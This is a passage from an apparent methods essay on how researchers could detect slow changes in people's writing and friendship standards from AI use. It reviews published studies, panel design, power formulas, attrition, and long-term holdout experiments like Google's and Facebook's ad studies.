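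What a writer asks an AI to do is also evidence of her standards. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had three models from 2026 rewrite 300 personal stories. The rewrites had fewer first-person pronouns and contractions, and an instruction to preserve the author's voice made the overall changes in style about a third smaller without reversing them. Someone who asks an AI to keep her voice has shown that she values it, even if the rewrite loses some of it. Her request and what she does with the rewrite are therefore better evidence of her standard than the rewrite itself.

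Effort is the hardest of these to interpret. If the woman spends 20 minutes on a letter that would once have taken her 30, she may have become less demanding or simply faster. A researcher can ask her to write a similar letter at each wave, let her stop when she thinks it is good enough, and have other people judge the letters blind. If the letters are as good as before, she has probably become more efficient. If they are worse, her cutpoint may have fallen, but she may also have been tired or short of time, so the researcher needs several letters from each wave to tell.

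### What finished writing leaves open

Finished texts are easy to collect in large numbers, but they are weak evidence that people's standards have changed. A tool may have written them, or the writer may be following a norm she doesn't share.

Peer review is an example of the first problem. Abdulhai and colleagues compared about 18,000 reviews of 9,000 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Each paper had one review by a person and one that a detector classified as AI-generated. The AI reviews put less emphasis on clarity and significance and more on things like reproducibility, and their scores were a point higher on average. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that AI has begun to change the criteria researchers use to evaluate science. This is true of the reviews that authors receive, but a reviewer who pastes in an AI review may hold the same criteria as before.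 To find out, researchers would need to have her judge papers without AI.

The longest record comes from *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed 14,262 papers from 44 proceedings of CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. Average word length stayed close to 5.2 characters from 1982 to 2020, then rose to 5.8 by 2026. Reading-ease scores, where lower means harder to read, fell from 32.3 in 2020 to 18.6 in 2026. Between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026, 12 of the paper's 14 measures shifted more than in any earlier comparison of consecutive three-year periods.

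The timing doesn't quite fit AI as the cause. The estimated break in word length and related measures came in 2021 or 2022, and authors had submitted the 2021 papers in September 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. CHI also replaced its page limits with a word limit in 2021. Kosch and colleagues conclude that AI sped up an older trend. That conclusion is uncertain because they didn't follow the same authors over time and the conference grew from 758 papers in 2020 to 1,703 in 2026, so the change may come from newcomers who write differently.

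The results for measures of style are also mixed. Vocabulary at CHI became more varied, although AI is commonly expected to make writing more uniform. In van Nuenen's experiment, AI rewriting also made the vocabulary of personal stories more varied. But *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), which examined over 37,000 papers on language technology and 3,000 passages with AI-improved versions, found less variety in AI-modified texts. So a rise or fall in variety is not a general sign of AI influence, let alone of changed taste.

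In CHI papers, the frequency of "delve" per 10,000 words rose from 0.07 in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then dropped to 0.06 in 2026. Other words associated with AI, such as "underscore", kept rising, so Kosch and colleagues think that newer models stopped producing "delve". Authors may also have avoided it because it had become known as a sign of AI writing. Neither explanation requires anyone to have liked the word more in 2024 than in 2022. AI-favored words have also spread in podcasts, where pasted text is less likely, but people can pick up a word without thinking it improves prose.

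Direct use of AI could be enough to explain large changes in published writing. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) examined traces of authors' native languages in research abstracts. These traces were weaker in recent papers, and having an AI model rewrite the abstracts weakened them by more than the difference between the periods before and after AI. That difference could therefore arise even if only some authors used AI, or used it for only part of their writing. The paper raises the possibility that reading AI text also changes people's writing norms, but does not test it.

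What people write may also reflect norms they don't share. A researcher may write dense prose because she thinks reviewers expect it, even though she dislikes reading it. We can separate her taste from the norm by showing her a plain and a dense version of the same paragraph and asking which she would rather read, then which she thinks reviewers would prefer. If she chooses the plain version for herself and the dense one for reviewers, her papers are evidence of the norm rather than her taste. If she later starts choosing dense versions for herself too, her own standard may have changed.

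Some readers may have liked AI-style prose from the start. In a small pilot reported in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, readers found AI-improved passages easier to understand and more exciting than the originals. So a writer who adopts that style could be getting closer to a standard she has always had.

For unaided writing to serve as a proxy for standards, participants should write on similar subjects for the same audience at each wave, without access to AI. The researchers should then check whether the people whose writing has become less personal also choose less personal letters in blind comparisons. If they don't, their writing is more likely to have changed because of habit, skill or imitation than because their standards changed.

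### What conversation logs measure

Companies that run AI systems have records of what millions of people asked for, accepted and complained about, often over many months. These logs seem well suited to detecting slow change, but the results depend heavily on whether researchers follow the same people over time.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. They also sampled about 1,000 conversations a day from everyone who had started using it in that period. Individual users changed little. Their messages became 6 to 10 percent more complex, judged by sentence length, while the change in the whole population was about three times as large. Most of the difference came from new users, who wrote differently from the start. Comparing the April conversations with the September ones would have made a change in who was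 using Copilot look like a change in individual users. Hicke and Tomlinson point out that the averages could also hide users who changed in different directions.

Hicke and Tomlinson also had an AI model label whether each conversation had completed the user's task. When two people judged a sample of the conversations, they agreed with each other on only 62 percent, with a kappa of 0.25. The model agreed with one of them 52 percent of the time and with the other 39 percent. In another set of logs, many conversations labeled "incomplete" contained no real task, such as those where the user had typed only "Hi". Hicke and Tomlinson therefore treat the label as a sign of how concrete the task was. A trend in it would be little evidence of a change in how easily users are satisfied.

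Phrasing is easier to measure, but it is mostly a matter of habit. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied about 140,000 chatbot sessions from 7,955 users, identified by internet address. They separated the content of users' requests from the wording. Wording settled within a few sessions, and phrases from a user's early sessions were 5 to 50 times more likely to recur. When users switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they began to vary their wording again.

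Zhu and colleagues mention earlier research on "criteria drift", in which people's standards for quality shift as they see what a model produces. Their own data can't show it because they analyzed only the opening message of each session. The woman may keep typing "please polish this letter" for two years while the letters she is willing to send change completely. Her later messages would be better evidence, especially if she asks for revisions and then stops. But if she asks for a warmer tone less often, she may care less about warmth, or the model may now supply it unasked.

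*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the subject of standards. The study used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. The classifiers looked for signs that a conversation could distort a user's picture of reality, replace her value judgments with the AI's, or lead her to act against her own values. They also rated related features, such as emotional attachment. Of the three dangers, potential distortion of reality was most often rated severe, in 0.076 percent of conversations.

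The classifiers rate what appears in one conversation. A user who regularly relies on the AI for value judgments counts as moderate, but a single conversation can't show what she does regularly. She may have asked five friends the same question that afternoon. A remark such as "you understand me better than anyone" counts toward moderate attachment. The user is judging how well he is understood, but the remark doesn't show what standard he is using. He may expect less of understanding than he used to, or his friends may be poor listeners.

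To validate the classifiers, Sharma and colleagues compared the classifiers' ratings with human ratings, and more than 95 percent were within one level. But the scale has only four levels, from none to severe, so a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Exact agreement, reported separately for each level, would be a stricter test.

They also looked for signs, such as regret, that the harm had actually happened. They found some cases in which users had acted on false beliefs or regretted sending a message the AI had written, but none in which value judgments had been distorted. Regret is a poor sign of a changed standard, because someone who judges by her new standard may see nothing to regret.

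To study trends over time, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential for these harms rose, especially from about June 2025. This was partly because risky subjects had become more common, but the share also rose within those subjects. The researchers couldn't tell whether that was because users had become more trusting, different people had started leaving ratings, or new models had changed the conversations. They did not track users from one conversation to the next, so they couldn't conclude from the rise that any individual had changed.

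To measure standards from conversation logs, researchers would need to follow consenting users and compare conversations with the same version of a model. They would also need to check the results against a more direct measure of standards. They could invite some of those users to make blind choices between the same texts at the start and end of a year, and see whether the people whose logs changed most were also those whose weights or cutpoints had moved.

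## Designing the panel: timing, length and sample size

A panel measures the same people repeatedly, and each round of measurement is called a wave. The smallest possible panel has two waves, as when people make the same blind choices at the start and end of a year. Whether a panel can reveal a slow change depends on when the first wave takes place, how many waves follow, how far apart they are and how many people take part.

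### A baseline before heavy use

The first wave should come before people start using AI heavily, because nobody can supply a missing baseline from memory. If a person's reference point closes 5 percent of the remaining gap each week, as in the earlier example, a panel that recruits her after six months will miss 74 percent of the change.

Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, recruited people who already used the AI companion apps Replika or Character.ai and had them talk to a plain chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, participants' ratings of the plain chatbot began to converge with their ratings of their own companions. People may carry expectations over from one chatbot to another. But nobody had measured what these people expected of a chatbot, or of a friend, before they had a companion, so the study may have started too late to capture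 a change in those expectations.

One baseline session is too few when a person's ratings can differ by a whole point between a good day and a bad one. Two or three sessions over several weeks give a more stable baseline and show whether their standard was already changing.

### Number of waves and total length

Two waves give a single difference, which can't show whether a change was steady, came all at once or had partly reversed. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. The chatbot group reported a stronger wish for company and support on days 7 and 14 (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale on day 7), but the groups did not differ on days 1 and 21. Surveys on only the first and last days would have missed this difference.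 The researchers compared the groups on five measures, most of them at several dates, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

Ratings from two waves can also mislead because someone who gives a letter 9 out of 10 has more room to go down than up. In a master's thesis, *The Geometry of Belief Change*, Epstein (2025) examined about 70,000 pairs of answers from three two-wave studies. Answers tended to move away from the nearer end of the scale by more than random error would explain. If heavy AI users start with higher ratings than the comparison group, their ratings may fall further even if nobody's standard has changed.

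A researcher can usually choose between adding waves and running the study for longer. According to *Optimal planned missing data design for linear latent growth curve models*, seven waves over 12 years may give no more statistical power than four waves over 14. Extra time helps so much because a steady change keeps growing while the noise in each rating stays the same. The spacing should fit the suspected change. If most of the change is likely to come early, waves at weeks 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, 26 and 52 will show its shape better than evenly spaced ones.

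### Recording what people used

People don't always do what a study asks, so a panel needs a record of actual use. Guingrich and Graziano had participants take time-stamped screenshots at the start and end of each session, which showed that they did their task on an average of 6.6 days a week. Hwang and colleagues asked 303 companion users for their chat histories. Only 167 shared them, and the weekly sessions drew on 139 whose records covered more than a month. People who share private conversations may differ from those who refuse, so a strict check on exposure can make the sample less typical.

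Logging can also change behavior, so Guingrich and Graziano waited until the final interview to ask permission to collect the conversations. For a study of letters, the log should record which messages a person drafted with AI, how much of each draft she kept and which model version wrote it.

The model version matters because companies replace their models. If a new one writes more warmly from the sixth month of a study, every participant's exposure changes at once. Hwang and colleagues avoided this by building their chatbot on one model, GPT-4.1. But over a year, participants might abandon an aging chatbot for a newer one. Researchers could instead let people use current products and stagger their start dates. A shift in standards that appears in the same calendar month for everyone would then suggest an effect of the update, while a shift that appears after the same number of months of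 use would suggest an effect of the use itself.

### People who leave and people who get used to the questions

Deng, Hillygus and colleagues report in *Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies* (2013) that a panel on the 2008 American election, with monthly interviews, lost 36 percent of its members in less than a year. This loss of members, called attrition, makes estimates less precise. It also biases them if the people who leave have changed differently from those who stay, and the panel's own data can't show whether they have.

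A refreshment sample can help show whether dropout has biased a panel's results. It is a new random sample from the same population, whose members answer the same questions at the same time as a later wave of the panel. Suppose 1,000 people join a panel, and the 640 who remain after a year now give voice an average weight of 0.58. People in the refreshment sample give it an average of 0.54. If dropout accounts for the whole gap, the 360 who left must now average about 0.47, so people who care less about voice were more likely to leave.

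Deng and colleagues simulated 500 panels in which people's later answers affected whether they stayed. A common correction, which assumes that dropout depends only on what the researcher has already observed, estimated the general level of the later answers at 0.54 on the model's scale, when the true value was 0.30. A refreshment sample lets researchers fit a model in which dropout also depends on the later answers, and this model recovered 0.30. That model would not fully correct the bias if dropout depended on particular combinations of earlier and later answers.

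Refreshment samples suit panels that follow people's ordinary AI use. They are less suited to experiments, because newcomers have not had the assigned exposure. Anyone who joins a year late may also have used AI for a year already, so new recruits can't replace a lost baseline.

The gap of 0.04 could also come from practice. If the panel met monthly, the 640 have judged letters 13 times and the newcomers once, so the 640 may have learned to notice voice by judging. Survey researchers call this panel conditioning, and their evidence on it is mixed. Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche (2017), in *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey*, found convincing evidence of it for at least some of that survey's questions. Pew Research Center, in *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research*, found little sign of it in its own national panel.

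Repeated surveys may change people's standards more easily than most other things they measure. *Investigating the effects of panel conditioning on the measurement of attitudes* describes a theory that repeatedly asking similar questions can change some respondents' attitudes. Few people ordinarily think about how much voice should count in a letter, so a monthly test could influence their standards more than the AI does.

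Some panels check whether repeated testing changes people's answers by comparing long-standing members with recent ones. *The AUTNES Online Panel Study 2017–2024* made this comparison among Austrian respondents, some of whom had taken part in as many as 23 waves. But long-standing members chose to stay, so they may differ from recent ones in other ways. A better check is to pick some members at random and measure them only at the first and last waves. If their standards change as much as everyone else's, the repeated testing is probably not responsible for the change.

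### Age, period and cohort

A man who becomes stricter about friendship between 2027 and 2029 has also aged two years and lived through whatever happened to everyone in that time. An age effect is a change caused by growing older, and a period effect is a change caused by events that affect everyone at the time. A cohort effect is a lasting difference between people who were born, or who started something, at different times.

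For AI use, the three quantities are months of use, the calendar date and the date a person started. Any two of them determine the third, which makes it impossible to separate steady trends in the three. Suppose ratings fall by 0.02 points for each month of use and nothing else matters. The data would look the same if use had no effect, everyone's ratings fell by 0.02 each calendar month, and people who started a month later gave ratings 0.02 higher. More data of the same kind can't distinguish between these explanations.

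People who joined Chatbot Arena later were harsher from their first recorded vote. This could be because they were a pickier kind of visitor, or because everyone had become pickier by then.

Researchers can remove the effects of ageing and outside events by subtracting the change in a comparison group from the change in AI users. The comparison group writes letters without AI but gets older at the same rate and lives through the same months. Unless the researchers assign AI use at random, the result may still reflect differences between people who choose to use AI and people who don't.

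### A slope for each person

To compare the groups, the researcher can fit a growth model, which gives every participant a line of her own:

rating = her starting level + (her slope × months since baseline) + error

A person's slope is their average change per month. The woman who went from 7 to 5 in a year has a slope of about −0.17 points a month. The model estimates the average slope in each group and how much individual slopes vary around that average. If AI use changes the standard, the average slopes should differ between groups.

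The example below uses the standard deviation of the ratings as its unit. It assumes that the groups' average slopes differ by 0.01 per month, or 0.12 after a year. Slopes within each group have a variance of 0.0009, or a standard deviation of 0.03, so individuals differ from one another by more than the groups do. If the average slope were zero without AI and −0.01 with it, 37 percent of the AI users would still have slopes above zero. The error variance is 0.5, so about half the variance in ratings at the start is noise.

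Zhao and Edland (2021), in *Power formulas for mixed effects models with random slope and intercept*, give the number of people needed:

people per group = 2 × (1.960 + 0.842)² × (slope variance + error variance ÷ S) ÷ (slope difference)²

The 1.960 comes from a two-sided test at the 5 percent level. The 0.842 comes from 80 percent power, which is an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. S describes the timing of the waves and is the sum of their squared distances, in months, from the average time of all the waves.

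With 13 monthly waves, from month 0 to month 12, the average time is month 6 and S is 182. Dividing 0.5 by 182 gives 0.00275, and adding the slope variance gives 0.00365. Dividing that by 0.01² gives 36.5, and multiplying by 2 × 2.802² gives 573 people per group. With five weekly waves in one month, S is only 0.625, and the same calculation gives about 126,000 people per group.

| Design | S | People per group |
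|---|---|---|
| Five weekly waves in one month | 0.625 | about 126,000 |
| 13 waves in six months | 45.5 | 1,867 |
| Two waves, a year apart | 72 | 1,232 |
| Five waves in a year | 90 | 1,014 |
| 13 waves in a year | 182 | 573 |
| 25 waves in two years | 1,300 | 202 |

Two waves a year apart detect change better than 13 waves in six months. If participants judged enough letters at each wave to halve the error variance, the yearlong monthly design would need only 357 people per group. Adding more waves could not bring the required number below 142, because people's true rates of change differ.

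These figures depend heavily on the assumed variances, which should come from a pilot study. In Zhao and Edland's example, an Alzheimer's trial, real differences between patients made up most of the variance. Extending that trial from 18 to 24 months reduced the number of patients needed per group only from 360 to 296.

### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that nobody drops out. Zhao and Edland's version for studies with dropout still uses the data people provided before they left. If 36 percent leave at an even rate over the year, the monthly design needs about 770 people per group at the start. (This assumes that starting levels have a variance of 0.5 and are unrelated to slopes.)

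The formula also assumes that slopes vary equally in both groups, but AI use might make some people much stricter and others more lenient. If the standard deviation of the slopes were 50 percent larger among AI users, each group would need 661 people. The formula further assumes that errors at different waves are unrelated, which would be false if a bad month affected two waves in a row.

The assumption of steady change is the most likely to fail. If the whole difference of 0.12 built up in the first three months and then stayed constant, the model would estimate a slope difference of about 0.007 a month, and the chance of detecting it would fall from 80 to about 50 percent. Morgan, White and Frost (2023), in *How important is the linearity assumption in a sample size calculation*, found in simulations that power can be far from the planned level when a treatment's effect doesn't grow in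 proportion to time. They suggest a model that lets each group's average take any value at each wave, although it loses some power if change is steady.

Even a study that meets every assumption reveals averages. Brandmaier, von Oertzen and colleagues (2018), in *Precision, Reliability, and Effect Size of Slope Variance*, discuss an index that gives the share of the variation in people's measured slopes that is real:

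slope variance ÷ (slope variance + error variance ÷ S)

The reliability of one person's estimated rate of change is about 0.1 percent with the five weekly waves and 25 percent with the 13 monthly waves. Reaching 80 percent would take 30 monthly waves, so a researcher could know that AI had changed a group's standard long before she could say whether it had changed any one member's.

### The AI panels so far

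Existing panels of AI users are much shorter than this.

| | *Tailored to you* | Guingrich and Graziano | Hwang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 5 days | 21 days, plus a follow-up four weeks later | 4 weeks |
| Started | 1,107 | 183 | 110 |
| Finished | 999 | 155 | 84 |
| Dropout | 10% | 15% | 24% |
| Comparison group | AI without personalization | Word games | None |
| Main outcomes | Closeness to the AI, disclosure, views on advice | Loneliness, social health, seeing the AI as humanlike | Perceptions of the chatbot, attachment |

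The largest comes from *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026). Participants talked to an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. The AI remembered earlier conversations with some participants, drew on a survey that others had filled in beforehand, and was not personalized for the rest. Closeness to the AI rose by about 0.15 points a session in all three groups, and participants also came to see it as more competent and useful. So personalization had little to do with these changes.

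Some of the results come close to measuring standards. After five days, participants agreed more strongly that it is acceptable to seek friendship from a chatbot (by 0.47 points) and to share intimate information with one (by 0.74). But every group used AI, so the increases could have come from the conversations, from answering the same questions twice, or from guessing what the researchers hoped to find.

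The conversation logs also differed from what people reported. Disclosures rose faster from day to day among participants whose AI had a memory, but these participants did not describe their conversations as more intimate than the other participants did. This result was exploratory.

Guingrich and Graziano included a group without the chatbot and found no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Chatbot users who saw Replika as more humanlike reported a greater effect on their relationships, but they were judging the cause themselves. With 155 people in two groups, a single survey could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. A change of 0.01 standard deviations a month would have reached 0.007 by day 21. The null result therefore rules out some large, fast effects but is not evidence against a slow one.

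Dropout could also explain the convergence in the panel by Hwang and colleagues. If the 26 people who left were the ones who disliked the plain chatbot, its average rating would have risen without anyone changing their mind. The chatbot also kept earlier conversations, so it may have become a better companion by the third week.

None of the three panels had people judge the same fixed texts or descriptions of friends at every wave, and the experiments on advice and confiding lasted only three or four weeks. A yearlong panel would be expensive but feasible. Akbulut and colleagues paid participants $20 an hour, as did Guingrich and Graziano. At that rate, 13 half-hour sessions for two groups of 573 would cost about $149,000 in wages.

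In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (August 2026) called for research on language models to move from judging single conversations to measuring how users change. For example, they write that a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation may be curious, but ten mentions across ten weekly sessions are more worrying. They want better measures of change in people, long-term datasets, and training methods that account for long-term effects. They also describe the flaws in each existing way of gathering data.

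| Way of gathering data | Weaknesses Mitchell and colleagues name |
|---|---|
| Randomized trials | Participants drop out, behave differently when they know someone is logging them, and usually take part for only a few weeks |
| Field studies of ordinary use | Outside events obscure causes, companies hold most of the data, and users may reveal more than they agreed to share |
| Simulated users | Long simulations become unrealistic, reproduce stereotypes and can't reveal risks absent from the model's training data |

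Simulated users help least in studying standards, because their taste in letters changes only as the language model predicts. A long panel with logs of ordinary use would combine the strengths of trials and field studies, but companies or users would have to share the data. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that people's goals change over long periods. Someone who begins the year writing to friends may end it writing job applications, so her earlier messages would be a poor baseline for her later ones.

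### Fewer people without exposure

Baselines are getting harder to find as more people use AI. In a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026, 49 percent used chatbots, up from about a third in 2024 (The Next Web, *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*). Akbulut and colleagues cite surveys in which around a quarter of US adults and over half of UK adults reported using AI every day.

US adults who still don't use chatbots are not typical. Sixty percent of them give lack of interest as the reason, and many of those might refuse to start for a study. If just the other 40 percent were willing, about one US adult in five would be eligible. A researcher would then have to screen about 5,600 adults to fill two groups of 573, even if every eligible person took part.

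However, the supply of people who can provide a baseline depends on the standard being studied. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes can still provide a baseline for a study of friendship. Only 10 percent of people in the Pew survey reported using chatbots for emotional support and 4 percent for companionship, so many people still have an idea of friendship that formed without chatbots. Researchers studying writing have less time to collect a baseline, because even people who never use a chatbot read messages that others have drafted with one.

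## Comparison groups made by random assignment

A panel can show that people who draft with AI give personal voice less weight than they did a year ago, but not what weight they would give it now if they had never used AI. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, because the same person can't both use AI and go without it for the same year. Researchers have to compare them with other people instead.

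People who choose not to use AI are a poor comparison group for people who do. Someone who starts using AI to draft letters may already have been losing patience with rambling ones, and her taste might have kept changing without AI. If a coin toss decides who uses AI, people like her are equally likely to end up in either group, and so are people with traits that nobody measured. If the same share of each group stays to the end, a difference between the groups that is too large for chance must come from the assignment.

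Chance differences shrink as the groups grow. If people's weights for voice have a standard deviation of 0.20, two random groups of 20 people will typically differ by about 0.06 at the start of the study. Two groups of 573, the size the yearlong monthly panel needed, will typically differ by about 0.01.

### Four designs

| Design | What the researcher assigns at random | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
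| Assigned exposure | Starting to use AI | Few people have not started already |
| Assigned abstention | Stopping for a while | Misses any change that doesn't reverse |
| Encouragement | An offer or reminder, with use left to the participant | Needs many more people |
| Long-term holdout | Never getting a product or feature | Someone has to maintain the group for years |

Randomly assigning people's exposure to AI is the most direct way to test what it does to them, and such a trial can run longer than the three weeks of Guingrich and Graziano's. *Advertising and the Cost of Search* (Acquisti, Cheyre and Firullo, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants browsed as usual for three months in one of three advertising environments, including one where a browser extension blocked most display ads. A study of letters could use a similar extension to add AI drafting to some people's email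 and remove it from others'.

In an encouragement design, researchers randomly choose who is encouraged to do something, and participants decide whether to do it. Suppose researchers offer a random half of participants a free AI writing subscription. After a year, 60 percent of the people with the offer draft with AI, compared with 20 percent of the others. The average weight of voice has fallen by 0.04 more in the group with the offer. Since the offer changed the behavior of only 40 percent of people, the effect on those people is a fall of 0.04 ÷ 0.40 = 0.10.

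This calculation assumes that the offer affects standards only by changing who uses AI. Weekly reminders that praise clear, polished writing would violate that assumption. It also assumes that nobody avoids AI because of the offer. The result does not apply to people who would use AI anyway or would refuse it whatever the offer. The design also needs more people, because the difference between the groups is only 40 percent as large as the effect itself. A study that needed 573 people per group would need about 3,600.

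### How Google measured what users had learned

Random assignment doesn't separate a lasting change in people from the effect of whatever they are currently using. Google ran into this problem with the ads on its search page. If the page carries more ads, people immediately click differently because the page has changed. Over some weeks, they may also learn that the ads are rarely worth clicking and stop paying attention to them, which Google's researchers call ads blindness. They call the opposite, a growing readiness to click, ads sightedness.

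Learned changes are often much smaller than the immediate effect, which shifts with the seasons and with updates to the system. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang report that it was basically impossible to correct for these shifts with statistical models. Instead, they followed the period of different ad loads with a period in which all groups received the same treatment.

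| Period | One group sees | The other group sees | What a difference in clicking means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Usual ads | Usual ads | The groups were not alike to begin with |
| Treatment, usually about three months | More ads | Usual ads | Immediate and learned effects, mixed together |
| After | Usual ads | Usual ads | People have learned something from the treatment |

In the last period the page is the same for everyone, so only people's past exposure can explain a difference.

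The drawback is having to wait months for a result. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore added a comparison with newly exposed users. Each day, they drew a fresh random set of users from a large pool that otherwise saw the usual ads, and showed them the experimental version for that day. These users and the continuously exposed group now saw the same version on the same day, but only the continuously exposed group had been seeing it for weeks. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, give the comparison as a formula, here in words:

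learned change = average for people with long exposure − average for people with new exposure

Google's researchers could therefore watch the learning as it happened. They tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, and after each one people's willingness to click drifted toward a new level. Exponential curves with a common learning rate fitted these drifts reasonably well, and the reference-point formula also produces an exponential curve.

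Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, found that people became less likely to click on ads (blindness) or more likely (sightedness) depending on the relevance of the ads they had previously seen or clicked and the quality of the pages those ads led to.

Google then cut the number of ads on its mobile search page by about half over two years. *Banner Ads Considered Harmful* (Gwern, 2017) quotes the original account of one step, in which, each week for ten weeks, Google switched another tenth of its traffic to fewer ads. Click rates rose at once in each batch of users and then kept climbing. Batches that had switched earlier had higher click rates than later ones, even when all were seeing the same version. However, Google found no statistically significant learned effect on how many people searched or how many tasks they brought to the search engine.

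LinkedIn used the same design on the ads in its mobile feed. In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019), about a million members in each fixed group saw a constant density of ads. About 50 million others saw the usual density nearly all the time and the experimental density on a randomly chosen 0.42 percent of occasions. Members with long exposure to dense ads clicked on them less than members who saw the same density only occasionally. The learned effects were much smaller than the immediate ones, but most had not leveled off after three months.

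None of this shows that people's standards have changed. A woman who no longer clicks on ads may judge any given ad just as she used to but expect the next one to be useless, or she may have lost the habit of looking at that part of the page. Google's method can show that people have changed, but finding out what has changed in them requires other measurements.

### A common-condition test of standards

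A common-condition test puts groups with different past exposure under identical conditions, so any remaining difference shows a lasting change in the people. To test standards, it has to equalize both the letters people judge and what they have recently read and written.

Suppose researchers randomly divide people who don't yet draft with AI into three groups. All three start with an average weight for voice of 0.60, which the researchers estimate from blind choices between letters. One group drafts with AI for a year, another starts only in its last week, and the third writes unaided throughout. Everyone then writes without AI for eight weeks.

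| | Weight of voice in the last week of the year | After eight weeks without AI for anyone |
|---|---|---|
| AI all year | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| AI in the last week only | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| No AI | 0.59 | 0.59 |

At the end of the year, the yearlong users are 0.13 below the people who wrote unaided. A single week of AI use accounts for 0.04 of this gap, and that part disappears once people stop. The remaining 0.09 is the difference between yearlong and new users. Both groups were drafting with AI when they made their choices, so this difference is the learned change. A researcher who had predicted a slow fall of at least 0.10 would be wrong to cite the 0.13 as support, because the learned change is slightly smaller than predicted.

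Eight weeks later, 0.06 of the 0.09 is left. This part may not be permanent, because a reference point that moves back by 5 percent of the remaining gap each week would leave 0.06 after eight weeks but only about 0.02 after six months. The researcher should therefore test people at several dates after they stop. If the difference is still 0.06 after six months, slow readjustment at that rate can't explain it.

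The same groups can also help test whether a change depends on the setting. If using an AI system makes people think of polish, as in Dietrich and List's theory, the yearlong users might judge differently from the new users when both are drafting with AI, but like everyone else when they write by hand. Such a change would be real, but it would depend on the setting as much as on the person.

A study could adapt Google's daily sampling by having each person in the group without AI use it for one randomly chosen week of the year, about 2 percent of the time. The researcher could then compare some new users with the yearlong users at every wave, though the number of new users each week would be small unless the study was very large.

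Sadeghi and colleagues propose a method that needs no newly exposed group. A researcher subtracts the gap between users and non-users at the start of the treatment from the gap later. If the gap was −0.04 in the first week and −0.13 in the last, the learned change is again −0.09. This method gives more statistical power, but it assumes that the immediate effect stays constant. Sadeghi and colleagues report that seasonal effects are rarely large enough to bias the result badly. In a year of AI use, a model update is a more likely source of bias.

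### Facebook's group without ads

In a long-term holdout, nearly everyone gets the product and a small random group never does. Facebook has kept such a group for its ads since 2013. It assigns people at random when they open an account, and the group contained 0.5 percent of users in 2022. People in the group see only a few ads, in places such as videos, and aren't told they are in it.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, surveyed 53,166 people in 13 countries, including 13,449 from the group without ads. They offered each person between $5 and $100 to give up Facebook for a month, and later carried out a random 2 percent of the choices. The median price for giving it up was $31.95 for people without ads and $31.04 for people with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study could reliably have detected a gap of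 $3.18. But people with ads spent 9.4 percent less time on the site. The results were similar for newer and older accounts.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that people either mind the ads little or get benefits from them that make up for the annoyance. Four of the seven authors worked for Facebook's owner, Meta, and held a financial interest in it. The survey reached only people who were still using Facebook, so it missed anyone the ads had driven away.

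Adaptation could explain the result too. People who have always had ads may have come to expect less of a social network, and so value Facebook with ads as highly as others value it without them. To check this with a common-condition test, Facebook could remove the ads for a month from some of the people used to them, then make everyone the same offer. If these people now asked for more money than people who had never had ads, their lower expectations would be a likely reason.

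Keeping the group is expensive because Facebook forgoes most of the advertising revenue its members would bring in. The group is 0.5 percent of 2.9 billion users, or about 14.5 million people. If they resemble other users, the lost revenue is somewhat under 0.5 percent of the site's total. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts from online platforms and universities listed further drawbacks, including engineering work, maintenance and withholding a better product from some users. Companies therefore tend to reserve dedicated holdouts for the changes with the greatest impact.

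The value of a holdout depends on how well short experiments predict long ones. Most of the experts thought effects rarely change direction over time. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 percent of the time. But effects often change in size. At Pandora, a music service, the effects of more ads could more than double between two months and one year. Facebook removed some quality signals, including ones against clickbait, from the ranking of posts shown to a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. These experiments measured clicks, visits and listening, so it is unclear how far the results apply to standards.

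An email service could likewise never offer AI drafting to a random 0.5 percent of new accounts, and years later invite their owners to judge the same letters as everyone else. These people could still use another company's AI or read what their friends had drafted with AI, which would shrink the difference between the groups. The service would also update its AI many times in those years. As Sigerson and colleagues point out, a comparison like this measures the effect of a whole sequence of versions, and it is hard to tell which one was responsible.

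### Two weeks without AI

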